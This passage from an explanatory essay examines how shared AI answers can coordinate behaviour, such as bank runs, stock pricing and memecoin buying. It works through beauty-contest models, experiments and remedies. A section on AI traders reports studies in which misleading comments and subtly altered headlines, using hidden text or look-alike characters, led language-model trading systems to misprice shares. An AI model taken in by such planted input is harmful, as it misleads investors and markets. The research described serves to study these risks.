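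A post can also come from a depositor. If 20 of the 100 depositors credibly announce that they have withdrawn their money, only 50 more have to leave for the bank to fail. Anna should then leave if she thinks each remaining depositor has more than about a 61% chance of leaving, compared with 69% before. A chatbot has no deposit to withdraw, so its warning brings the bank closer to failure only if somebody acts on it.

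In their 2023 draft, Cookson and colleagues found that negative tweets during the run on SVB affected share prices roughly ten times as much when the writer belonged to the start-up community. Such writers were likely to be SVB customers or to know some. But a depositor may suspect that a stranger who posts a warning has bet against the bank's shares. She may think a chatbot is more neutral, and neutral advice was more effective in the experiment by Kuang and colleagues.

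Social media and chatbots differ most in what readers can see. Cookson and colleagues argue that social media coordinates people better than word of mouth because it is faster, reaches people far beyond the author's acquaintances and lets anyone contribute. A chatbot is just as fast and can draw on as many sources, but its reply normally appears on one person's screen. A social media post shows how often people have shared it and how they replied, so a depositor can see whether other customers of her bank are taking it seriously.

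This makes a chatbot better suited to calming one depositor than a crowd. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, language models played a representative group of depositors who had just seen a viral post about their bank. They were much less likely to withdraw after the bank sent them direct, personal messages with strong reassurances. A chatbot could give similar reassurance to everyone who asked. But Anna will keep her money in the bank only if she is at least 60% confident that it will survive, and she can't tell from the chatbot's reply how many of the people who shared the post have asked the same question.

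## Coordinated buying and selling

While a depositor only chooses whether to stay or leave, an investor has to decide how much a share is worth. If she plans to sell it soon, that depends on what other people will pay. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects the others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same.

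### How far a public estimate pulls prices

Morris and Shin built their 2002 model around this "beauty contest", in which people want to be both right and close to the average. Unlike the bank example, the model always has exactly one equilibrium, so a public estimate can't select among several outcomes. It can only pull everyone towards itself, by an amount that can be calculated from the model.

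Suppose a large number of traders each name a price for a share whose true value, θ, none of them knows. Each trader loses more the further her price is from θ, and also the further it is from the other traders' prices. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about matching. Her best price is

(1 − *r*) × (her guess of θ) + *r* × (her guess of the average price).

Everyone sees the same public estimate *y*, and each trader also has a private estimate *x*. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public estimate has precision *a* and the private estimate has precision *b*, a trader's best guess of θ is (*ay* + *bx*)/(*a* + *b*).

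Now suppose all the other traders put a weight of *w* on the public estimate and 1 − *w* on their private ones. In a large crowd the private errors cancel out, so the average price is *wy* + (1 − *w*)θ. Anna doesn't know θ, so she uses her guess of it. Her best price then puts a weight of *rw* directly on *y* and 1 − *rw* on her guess of θ. Her private estimate makes up *b*/(*a* + *b*) of that guess, so its total weight is (1 − *rw*)*b*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium she weighs the evidence as everyone else does, so

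1 − *w* = (1 − *rw*)*b*/(*a* + *b*),

which gives

*w* = *a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

| Desire to match, *r* | Weight on the public estimate if both are equally precise | Weight if the public estimate is a quarter as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 83% |

The first row shows a pure information effect, because traders who don't care about matching use the public estimate only to judge what the share is worth. Any additional effect in the lower rows is due to coordination. Suppose the share is worth $100 and a broadcast answer from an AI system puts it at $110. With equal precisions, the same $10 error raises the average price to $105 if nobody wants to match and to about $108.30 if *r* is 0.8.

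Higher-order beliefs explain the extra pull of the public estimate. Suppose Anna's private estimate is $90 and the public estimate is $110. If the two are equally precise, her best guess is $100. The other traders have also seen the public estimate, so she expects their average guess to be $105. She expects them to put one another's average guess at $107.50, and the next layer of beliefs gives $108.75. Each further layer is closer to $110, because the public estimate is the only evidence she knows they all have. The more she wants to match the other traders, the more these layers affect her choice.

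Morris and Shin show that people who want to differ from the crowd rely more on their private evidence. If the public and private estimates are equally precise, traders who care as much about avoiding the average as about being right put only a third of the weight on the public estimate. An investor looking for shares that others have overlooked may want to differ in this way, while one who expects to sell next week has more reason to match the crowd.

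### Can a better public estimate do harm?

In this model, improving the public estimate can push prices further from the true value, θ. Traders who guess the average well gain at the expense of those who guess it badly, so society gains only when prices are close to θ. Traders put extra weight on the public estimate because it helps them guess the average, and this magnifies the estimate's errors.

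The table shows this for *r* = 0.75, where the problem is worst. Each trader's private estimate has a typical error of $10.

| Precision of the public estimate, compared with private ones | Its typical error | Average squared pricing error | The same if nobody wanted to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public estimate | – | 100 | 100 |
| One-sixteenth | $40 | 128 | 94 |
| One-eighth | $28 | 133 | 89 |
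| One-half | $14 | 100 | 67 |
| Equal | $10 | 68 | 50 |

The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the harmful cases are unrealistic. Under Morris and Shin's condition, making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if *a*/*b* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is at most one-eighth. The public estimate would therefore have to be less than one-eighth as precise as what each trader knows privately.

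At *r* = 0.75, traders do better with no estimate at all than with one less than half as precise as their own evidence. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) reports Svensson's argument that withholding public information helps only if private information is better. Research from 2000 found that public forecasts of the economy were better than private ones.

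The reply is convincing for central banks, and probably also for an AI system that has read far more about a company than the typical investor has. One limit, which Cornand and Heinemann note, is that a public estimate can do harm even when it is more precise than people's private estimates, if those private estimates share some of their errors. Investors who all did their "private" research with the same chatbot would share errors.

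The other limit is that Svensson's argument is about how far each trader's price is from the truth, while a market's price is closer to the average of the traders' prices. Independent private errors largely cancel out in that average, but the error in a public estimate does not, because all the traders share it. If there are 100 traders, and the public estimate and each trader's private evidence are equally precise, Morris and Shin's formula implies that an authority interested only in the average would want each trader to put 99% of the weight on private evidence. Morris and Shin call this example simplistic, because real investors' private evidence usually has sources in common.

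### People reason fewer steps than the theory assumes

The formula also assumes that traders reason through endless layers of beliefs about one another's beliefs. In an experiment that Cornand and Heinemann published in 2014, people in pairs each received two equally precise signals about an unknown number, one shared with their partner and one private, and knew which was which. They earned more the closer their choices were to the number and to each other, and the researchers varied how much each kind of closeness counted.

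When only accuracy counted, people weighed the private and common signals equally, as they should. They put more weight on the common signal as matching became more important, but significantly less than the theory predicts. Even when only matching counted, and both players could have followed the common signal exactly, they gave some weight to their private signals.

Most participants behaved as if they reasoned at most two steps ahead. They took into account that the other person had also seen the public signal, but not that the other person was making the same allowance for them. With equal precisions and *r* at 0.8, someone who reasons two steps ahead gives the public signal a weight of 70%, compared with 50% for someone who ignores the other person and 83% in equilibrium. Cornand and Heinemann prove that if everyone stops at two steps, a more precise public signal always brings people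 closer to the truth in Morris and Shin's model. In their simulations, a more precise public signal could do harm when people reasoned three steps ahead, but only if they cared a lot about matching and the public signal was imprecise compared with the private ones.

Actual traders may therefore overreact to a broadcast answer less than the table suggests. But two steps still produce a large coordination effect, and the participants had only a number to follow, with no source that might seem authoritative and no crowd visibly reacting to it.

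### Markets full of AI traders

AI systems that trade can act alike without any public announcement. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. The models they list range from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most are small or inexpensive versions such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

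For each model, the researchers removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across models. The more capable two models were on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the more closely their remaining trading agreed. Whether the same company had made both models made no significant difference.

Agreement matters because independent mistakes cancel out in a large market and shared ones do not. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across *N* traders is

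(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. The average across 100 models with these correlations would therefore have almost 50 times the variance of the average across 100 independent models.

The link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. The 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so they are not independent observations. Weak models may also answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with everything. The remainders aren't necessarily mistakes, either. If two good models both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion, this method counts their agreement as correlated behaviour unrelated to the price gap. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that such behaviour can be well reasoned.

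They then simulated a market in a single share for 100 rounds. The share's value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. Copies of a single model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite) traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price followed the value more closely as the researchers replaced more noise traders with AI. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was about $1.30 for Gemini, $1.70 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when the price differed from the value.

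Agreement helped in these markets because the information was good. In the last experiment, every AI trader received eight misleading comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use the lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with misleading ones.

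This is good evidence that a shared false signal can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but weaker evidence about how likely that is. The comments were unanimous, never stopped and gave instructions, and the market had no informed people or AI systems with other sources who could have profited by correcting the price. With only three models and three runs per condition, the experiment also can't show that more capable models do more damage.

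The AI traders in this market shared a signal, but nothing in the set-up led them to act on what they expected others to do. They saw prices, their own holdings and the comments, and received nothing extra for matching each other's trades. A trader that believed the comments would have sold even if no other trader had read them. In Morris and Shin's terms, this is the case where *r* is 0 and traders have almost no private evidence, so they give nearly all the weight to the shared source. If a trader also wanted to match the others, it would have even less reason to trade differently when it began to doubt the comments.

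False information can also be subtle. The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes how Advije Rizvani, Giovanni Apruzzese and Pavel Laskov built ten trading systems that used language models to judge financial headlines. They then altered headlines in ways people would barely notice, such as hiding text or replacing letters with near-identical characters. All ten systems were vulnerable. In the worst case, an attack on one share on one day reduced a system's overall return by about 18 percentage points. If many funds used similar systems and the same news feed, one altered headline could mislead them all.

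### Are professional portfolios converging?

The Straits Times also reports on a study of nearly one million fund holdings, which found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread. The study, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen, reports that similarity rose by 58% among institutions that had adopted AI and by 19% among others. But the paper describes a simulation that varies how much AI institutions use and generates synthetic portfolios designed to resemble real holdings statistically, so the 58% does not directly measure what funds own.

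They propose that institutions with similar tools receive the same signal of an opportunity and buy the same shares. Each would rather trade alone, because a profitable pattern disappears faster when more people trade on it. In their model, such a pattern loses half of its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI was widespread. Like the drivers choosing between two routes, an investor who knew that everyone else had received the same tip would have a reason to ignore it.

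That can change once the funds all own the same shares. If a few have to sell quickly, the price falls for everyone, and a fund that expects the others to sell does better by selling first. A broadcast warning about the shares would then work much like a warning about a bank. The Straits Times notes that none of the recent studies proves AI will make markets more fragile, and that crowded trades were common in American markets long before AI.

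### What happens when ChatGPT is down

ChatGPT outages let researchers study real investors because each outage suddenly removes a source that many people use. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 full outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 stocks during each outage with trading at the same times on the previous five days.

Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, while indirect measures of disagreement, based on unusually heavy trading, rose. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in five-minute price changes explained 11.4% of the variation across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. Market-wide volatility was 27.5% lower during outages.

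When ChatGPT was available, share prices tended to fall further in the minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then recover over the following days. That looks more like overreaction than good information. Prices did not reverse in this way after heavy buying, and the overreaction was weaker for companies that had been in the news a lot. Xiaoxue He suggests that ChatGPT's answers are less uniform when it has more material to draw on.

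The outages are a good test because investors could not have planned for them, but the evidence linking ChatGPT to coordinated trading is incomplete. If ChatGPT pushed small investors to the same side of the market, their orders should have been more lopsided when it was working. The study found no significant difference in how lopsided they were, only that the balance of orders was steadier. The fall in market-wide volatility is also surprisingly large for a 5.6% drop in small investors' trading, perhaps because professionals lost access to the same tool or because some of the 21 outages happened on calm days.

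The study explicitly attributes the pattern to a shared source rather than to people imitating one another. It has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT or of any individual's trades, so it can't rule out that some investors were also thinking about ChatGPT's other users. But investors could have learned little about those users from ChatGPT's private replies.

Investors who trade alike can also trade better. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes research co-authored by Xiumin Martin, an accounting professor. Since ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades have become more like those of large institutions, particularly around quarterly earnings calls, when there is a lot to read quickly. This fits with the finding about companies in the news. ChatGPT may help people interpret information when there is plenty of it, but mislead them in similar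 ways when there is little.

### How closely investors follow AI advice

Experiments on individual investors show how strong the information effect can be when matching plays no role. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants choosing a pension portfolio received either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. The gap between the two groups' portfolios was 39% of the gap between the recommendations for expected return, 34% for risk and 28% for the number of products held.

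If we treat this as a weight of about one-third on the AI's advice, we can use Morris and Shin's formula to illustrate how much a desire to match others might add. With *r* at 0.8, the weight would rise from 33% to 71% in equilibrium, or to 51% if people reasoned only two steps ahead. This is only an illustration, since a pension saver gains nothing by matching other savers. But it suggests that people who follow advice cautiously on their own could follow it much more closely in a market where they expected others to follow it too.

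Bad advice can also be influential. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when the chatbot appeared to belong to a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. Paid human advisers had significantly less influence.

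In the experiment by Kuang and colleagues, by contrast, advice from someone with a stake in the outcome barely changed what players chose. Those players had to consider whether their partners would trust the adviser, while the fund investors only had to be persuaded themselves.

What AI systems recommend also matters. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead more people to hold diversified share funds, reduce their share holdings as they age and keep larger emergency savings. If millions of people did this, their purchases would be correlated, but they would spread their money over many companies instead of crowding into one. They could also do it without considering one another's choices, because a diversified fund suits a long-term saver whatever other people buy.

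The advice also varied with people's gender, financial literacy and experience of AI. About two-thirds of the difference between the share holdings recommended to men and women came from what they wrote to the model, and one-third came from gender labels on otherwise identical requests.

There is less evidence on how often advice leads to a trade. The broker Public found that almost half of the conversations with its AI research assistant were followed by a transaction within 24 hours, according to Axios' *Public launches AI-powered brokerage* (2025). Many of these customers were probably about to trade anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many trades the assistant caused.

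### Tokens that an AI account names

*Memecoins*, which are cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, are a cleaner example of a beauty contest. They have no earnings, so their price depends almost entirely on what others will pay. In Morris and Shin's formula, *r* is therefore close to 1, and traders give nearly all the weight to the public signal, even if it reveals very little about the token's value.

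In October 2024, an anonymous user created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), inspired by posts from Terminal of Truths, an AI account on X. The account soon endorsed the coin. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), enthusiasts promoted the coin to one another and bought so much that its total market value passed $500 million in just over a week.

Here buyers very probably did act on what they expected others to do. The endorsement contained no information about future earnings, because the coin would have none. It was also public, and buyers could see one another responding to it. GOAT is therefore the closest of these cases to a broadcast answer. But it is a single case, which people remember because the price rose so much. The enthusiasts' own posts were also public signals, and nobody can say how the coin would have done without the endorsement.

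A more systematic record exists for aixbt, an AI agent that scans social media and market data and names tokens as promising. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, cites a tracker showing that 48% of the tokens it promoted rose afterwards, with an average return of 19%. This is weak evidence of influence, because more than half of the tokens did not rise and there is no comparison with similar tokens that aixbt did not mention. Since aixbt looks for tokens already attracting attention, some of them might have risen anyway.

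Hidden owners can also produce a sudden price rise. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) examined 707 memecoins that had more than doubled in price, using data from October 2024 to January 2025. For some of these coins, the creators or largest holders had spread their holdings over many addresses to look like independent investors. Such addresses controlled about 40% of the supply on average. Owners with that much control could push up the price just after an AI account mentioned their token, which would look to outsiders like a crowd following the AI.

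Even if a token's buyers do respond to one another, they can't all be right in expecting to sell at a higher price, whereas depositors at a sound bank can all be right to stay. Suppose that the token's price in dollars always equals the number of people who hold it. Anna is the tenth buyer and pays $10. If 70 more people buy after her, she can sell for $80. Her $70 profit comes from later buyers, and if everyone eventually sells, all the gains and losses add up to zero.

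An AI account's endorsement can start a rush to buy as long as each buyer expects others to buy after her, but the last buyers lose, so the endorsement can't produce a stable outcome the way a reassurance can at a bank. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found this pattern in a related market, tokens linked to AI systems that make investments. The tokens' prices peaked at about the same time and then fell by 93% on average, and early buyers profited at the expense of later ones. The study attributes the rise to excitement about AI and contrasts it with "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which organisers tell a messaging group what to buy.

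AI also affects cryptocurrency markets by writing trading bots. *AIDA* (2026) studied bots that profit from small price differences and from the order in which a blockchain processes transactions. On the blockchain Base, bot operators created about 24% fewer new contracts during hours when OpenAI's services were down, although the true fall could be anywhere from 1% to 41%. Bots already running traded as usual. They did not need an AI system's answer when trading, so an outage could not remove a shared signal from their decisions. They may still behave alike if one model wrote much of their code, but they compete for the same profits, and each would do better if the others missed the opportunity.

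## Ways to weaken or use the coordinating effect

A broadcast warning can start a bank run if enough depositors read it, interpret it the same way, expect one another to act on it, and would lose money by not withdrawing when the others do. Changing any of these conditions can weaken the effect. But each change has a drawback, and some also make broadcast reassurances less effective.

### Telling fewer people

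In Morris and Shin's model of traders, a poor public estimate can be worse than none, because traders give it too much weight. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2008) argues that an authority should publish the most accurate estimate it can, but sometimes to only part of the public, rather than withhold a poor one. The people who receive it make better decisions. They also rely on it less than they would if everyone had it, because they know that some others can't act on it.

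Cornand and Heinemann's 2006 working paper gives the best share of people to inform as

(*a* + *b*)/(3*rb*),

or everyone if the result is above 1. As before, *a* and *b* are the precisions of the public and private estimates, and *r* measures how much traders care about matching one another. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which *r* is 0.75 and private estimates have a typical error of $10. With no public estimate, the average squared pricing error is 100.

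| Precision of the public estimate, compared with private ones | Best share to inform | Average squared error at that share | The same if everyone is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth | 47% | 98 | 128 |
| One-eighth | 50% | 96 | 133 |
| One-half | 67% | 83 | 100 |
| Equal | 89% | 67 | 68 |
| Twice | 100% | 41 | 41 |

Limiting the audience for an estimate helps a lot when the estimate is poor, but hardly at all when it is as precise as what traders already know. If it is at least twice as precise as that, everyone should have it, however much traders want to match each other's actions. There would therefore be little reason to limit the audience for an AI system's answers about a company if they are far more precise than what most investors know.

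*Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2012) tested partial disclosure in Strasbourg with 126 participants, mainly students, in groups of seven. As in Cornand and Heinemann's experiment with pairs, everyone received a private signal about an unknown number. Pay depended mainly on matching the rest of the group. In one version, all seven also saw a public signal. In another, only five saw it, and the other two had to choose the number given by their private signal.

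In the 12 groups where both signals were equally precise, the average weight on the public signal fell from 68% to 48%, but only because two people in each group had no public signal to follow. The other five gave it a weight of 67%, almost the same as when everyone had it, although the theory predicted a fall from 87% to 70%. They seem to have ignored that some of their group had not seen it. In the six groups with a less precise public signal, participants who saw it relied on it slightly less, but the difference was borderline.

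Partial disclosure could still protect the 100-depositor bank. If only 60 depositors receive a warning and the rest stay, withdrawals cannot reach 70. A depositor who knows this will stay too. If the 60 ignore the warning's limited reach, as the participants in Strasbourg did, and withdraw, each will give up 10 unnecessarily, but the bank will survive.

This protection lasts only as long as the warning doesn't spread. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016), a theoretical study, adds leaks to the model. People who miss the announcement later get a noisy version of it from the media or from watching others, and the informed group anticipates this. When the public and private signals are equally precise and the desire to match is at its strongest, the best share of people to inform is 67% without leaks. It falls to 38% if the leaked version has a correlation of 0.5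 with the original, and to 28% if the correlation is 0.75.

Cornand and Heinemann think informed traders may keep the news to themselves, since it gives them an advantage over other traders. A depositor who has already withdrawn her money has no such advantage, and may well warn her friends.

In *Can central banks talk too much*, Cornand and Heinemann suggest ways to limit an audience, such as choosing media with few readers, publishing at irregular times or putting information on a page that is hard to find. An AI company could similarly give its assessment of a bank only to people who ask for it. In the working paper, they write that it would be best to inform everyone while each person believed that nobody else knew, but that this seems impossible. Private chatbot replies come close to this, at least until users consider that others may be asking too.

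### Making the answers differ

An AI system could also answer everyone but vary its answers, so that Anna can infer less from her own reply about what other depositors have read. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) show in *Similarity of Information in Games* that the kind of variation matters. In their model, more correlated information can make a large run impossible.

For example, suppose depositors receive good, middling or bad reports about their bank, and a run requires everyone with a middling or bad report to withdraw their money. Anna, who has a middling report, thinks another depositor has a 20% chance of a bad report, 60% of a middling one and 20% of a good one, so she sees an 80% chance that he will withdraw. Now suppose it becomes rarer for one person to get a good report while another gets a bad one. This makes the reports more correlated overall, but it may also mean that middling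 reports are paired with good ones more often, so that Anna's figures become 15%, 60% and 25%. She then sees only a 75% chance that the other depositor will withdraw, which may be too low for her to join a run.

The coordinating effect depends on how likely each reader thinks it is that others have received the same message. An AI company could reduce this probability by warning a random half of the people who ask about any bank. Anna would then expect about 50 warnings, too few to cause a failure, but she would learn nothing about the bank from her own warning. If the company varied only the wording, she would still learn about the bank, but everyone else would get the same advice.

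Standard diversity measures can miss this distinction. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that asking models for more variety, or training them further, could raise the diversity scores of teaching materials while concentrating their content even more on common practices.

Researchers also disagree about how easy it is to get useful variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that prompts a provider can add without involving the user increased measured diversity across 12 topics and 15 models, but it does not settle how they affected quality. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that reliable methods are lacking, that making word choice more random adds more incoherence than novelty, and that alignment training reduces diversity. Ballestero and colleagues found that models were worse than people at choosing different answers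 from one another, even at extreme levels of randomness.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, compared several remedies in a simulation of AI agents that manage their clients' investments. An agent's view of each share depends partly on its AI provider, partly on influences common to all providers and partly on the client. With a very large number of clients, their combined views vary as much as those of

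1/[(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

independent investors. Here *h* is the share of variation that comes from individual clients, *ρ* is the share of the rest that all providers have in common, and *H* measures how concentrated the market is. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and *ρ* at 0.48, and takes *H* to be 0.66 because one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026. The result is about 2. Even with a huge number of tiny providers, it would be only 3.5.

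Kohli then measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The table shows how each remedy changed this figure when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten providers of equal size | About 0% |
| More personalised views | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | 0% to +12% |
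| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −35% |
| Giving agents different risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Adding noise also made agents trade far more, which left clients worse off by the equivalent of up to 2.26 percentage points of return a year. The combination did not measurably harm clients.

More varied views did little because views mostly move money from one share to another. Agents sell across the whole market when automatic rules make them cut risk after prices become volatile or losses mount, and agents with similar rules sell at the same time. Having more providers helped when only one went wrong. Misleading pessimistic information lowered the market by 1.05% when it affected a provider with 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. When it reached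 every provider, the market fell by over 1.2% in both setups.

Kohli also proposes a fragility index that a supervisor could calculate from public prices and the agents' total trading, without seeing any client's account. It rises with market volatility, the effect of trades on prices and the size of daily swings in the agents' combined orders. In each of 240 simulated economies, Kohli used the first half to forecast the worst falls in the second. In the economies reserved for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls. The similarity of agents' views explained 12%, and the concentration of providers explained none.

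This result is a good reason not to judge the risk of a crash by the number of AI companies. But it comes from a single simulation whose agents follow fixed rules instead of using language models. Because no agent considers what the others will do, the simulation tests remedies for correlated behaviour, not for the coordination effect.

In the bank example, the equivalent of the most successful remedy is to give the agents different withdrawal limits. Suppose 100 AI agents manage the deposits, and a shared answer puts the chance of failure at 50%. If every agent's limit is a 40% chance of failure, they all withdraw and the bank fails. If their limits are spread evenly between 10% and 90%, about half withdraw and the bank survives. However, those that withdraw give up 10 each, and many agents are using limits that don't suit their owners.

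### Changing what the answer says

The sentence "This bank has lost money and its depositors are likely to leave" combines evidence about the bank with a guess about people. An AI system could report what the accounts show and say separately that it doesn't know what depositors will do. It could also show that the outcome depends on depositors by giving the bank's chance of failure if they all stay and if they all leave.

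Such an answer keeps the information but doesn't present a run as the expected outcome. It would also be accurate whatever depositors did. But they would still know that others were reading it, and a reminder that a run would destroy the bank might make some of them worry about one.

The experiments on bank runs don't settle whether an AI could help prevent runs by leaving forecasts of withdrawals out of its answers. Arifovic and Jiang's players followed random forecasts when they were unsure what the others would do, which suggests that leaving forecasts out could remove one cause of runs. But the players never saw a message that separated the evidence from the forecast, and Sandri and colleagues' survey measured only individual reactions.

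Baeriswyl and Cornand also tested making the message ambiguous. In a third version of their experiment, all seven participants received the public signal, but each saw it with a different small error, as if each had understood an announcement slightly differently. This reduced the average weight on the signal to 50%, about the same as informing only five people.

In theory, restricting the audience and being ambiguous are equivalent. In the last example where restricting the audience helped, informing 89% of traders has the same average effect as informing all of them with a separate error of about $5 for each. Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer ambiguity because it treats everyone alike and doesn't depend on keeping a secret. Central bankers have long used ambiguity. In 1987 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, joked that he had learned to "mumble with great incoherence".

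The laboratory result may have a simpler explanation, since many participants just chose the midpoint between their two signals, even when the theory called for less weight on the public one. Ambiguity also gives people worse information, and in this model a vague answer reduces coordination only if people interpret it differently.

### Changing what depositors stand to lose

Deposit insurance weakens the coordinating effect without changing the answer. Suppose it reduces the loss from staying at a failed bank from 15 to 1. Staying then pays 10(1 − *p*) − *p* = 10 − 11*p* on average, so a depositor should leave only if *p*, the chance of failure, is above 10/11, or about 91%, instead of 40%.

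With insurance, a warning has little effect if depositors are very unsure how others will react. If Anna sees a 60% chance that everyone will follow the warning and a 40% chance that everyone will ignore it, she withdraws her money if it is uninsured but keeps it in the bank if it is insured. When depositors have slightly different private estimates of the bank's breaking point, insurance lowers the cutoff for a run from 60 withdrawals to about 9, so only extremely fragile banks are in danger.

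Insurance helps much less if Anna is confident about what the others will do. If she thinks each of them independently has an 80% chance of leaving, the bank is 99% likely to fail, and she should leave even with insurance. Insurance raises the chance of each person leaving at which she should leave too, but only from 69% to about 76%. A run also remains an equilibrium, because losing 1 is worse than losing nothing.

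These figures are arithmetic, not evidence about real insurance schemes. However, Sandri and colleagues found that telling people about deposit insurance made them less inclined to withdraw their money. Somebody has to pay for the insurance when banks fail. Insured depositors also have less reason to check a bank's accounts themselves, so they may depend more on shared answers. The insurance may give large depositors little protection, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

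Suspending withdrawals can also limit the damage from a false warning. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, a strong bank that suffers a run because of a misleading public signal stops paying out when its cash runs low, and later reopens. Depositors who were still waiting get their money back but can't use it in the meantime. Weaker banks can still fail in this model even if they are solvent.

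### When publicity helps

Some groups need a public answer to reach a better outcome. Suppose 100 companies use an old technical standard. Each gains 5 by switching to a new one if at least 70 switch, and loses 5 if fewer do. A company that gets a private recommendation has no reason to think the others will switch, so it keeps the old standard. A broadcast recommendation can make each company at least 50% confident that enough others will switch, so they all switch and gain.

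In arguing for a smaller audience, Cornand and Heinemann assume that matching one another benefits individuals but not society. They cite work by George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan and by Christian Hellwig, in which society also gains from coordination and more precise public information always helps. Baeriswyl and Cornand's participants also earned more as a group when their choices were close together. They averaged 306 points a round when everyone saw the public signal clearly, compared with 171 when only five people saw it and 180 when it was ambiguous.

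An evacuation order needs to be public and to send people along different routes. People who might otherwise wait to see what their neighbours do will leave if they know that everyone has heard the order. The same announcement can prevent traffic jams by giving each district its own route, like the number-plate rule for drivers.

Making answers about a bank less public can weaken reassurances more than warnings. When Anna couldn't tell whether an answer had gone to all 100 depositors or only to her, a warning could still start a run, but a reassurance could not stop a full panic. Insurance makes reassurances more effective. If Anna loses only 1 by staying at a bank that fails, she needs to be just 9% confident that it will survive, so even a reassurance that few others are likely to have read can persuade her to stay. This is a strong argument for changing the payoffs before restricting the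 audience.

According to Basak and colleagues, a planner who fears the equilibrium with the largest run should want depositors to have less similar information, while one who expects the equilibrium with the smallest run should want them to have more similar information. Their theory does not determine which equilibrium to expect.

### Who chooses the outcome

The depositors at a sound bank all prefer calm, so it is easy to say which outcome an AI system should encourage. It is harder when companies are split evenly between two standards, because a public recommendation then determines which of them pay to switch. The developer may influence the outcome unintentionally, through the system's training or usual wording. For example, simply rewarding accuracy can favour a run, as the bank forecasts showed.

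Central banks also influence such outcomes, but under public scrutiny. Cornand and Heinemann point out that central banks' independence in a democracy depends on accountability and transparency, so the banks cannot withhold most important information from parts of the public. A private AI company may have no comparable duty to explain why it gave information to some people and not others.

People who miss a public signal can lose out to those who see it. When only five of the seven participants in Strasbourg saw the signal, those five earned an average of 270 points a round, while the other two lost 75. The experimenters chose the two at random each round, so everyone was informed some of the time. Outside the laboratory, the same people could miss out every time, especially if a company limited its audience by charging for answers, one of the methods Cornand and Heinemann list. At a weak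 bank, the depositors who received the warning could take their money out at the expense of those who didn't. Personalised answers can create the same inequality less visibly, because Anna may never find out that her neighbour received a warning.

People also have more reason to manipulate an answer when it is public. Someone who has bet against a bank's shares gains little by changing what one depositor reads in private, since that causes at most one withdrawal. A false broadcast answer could cause 100 withdrawals if depositors expect one another to follow it. In Kohli's simulation, corrupting one of ten equal providers did about 80% less damage than corrupting the dominant one, so a more varied market would make an attack less rewarding. But if depositors suspect that someone has tampered with an AI system's answers, they will also expect one another to ignore its reassurances.
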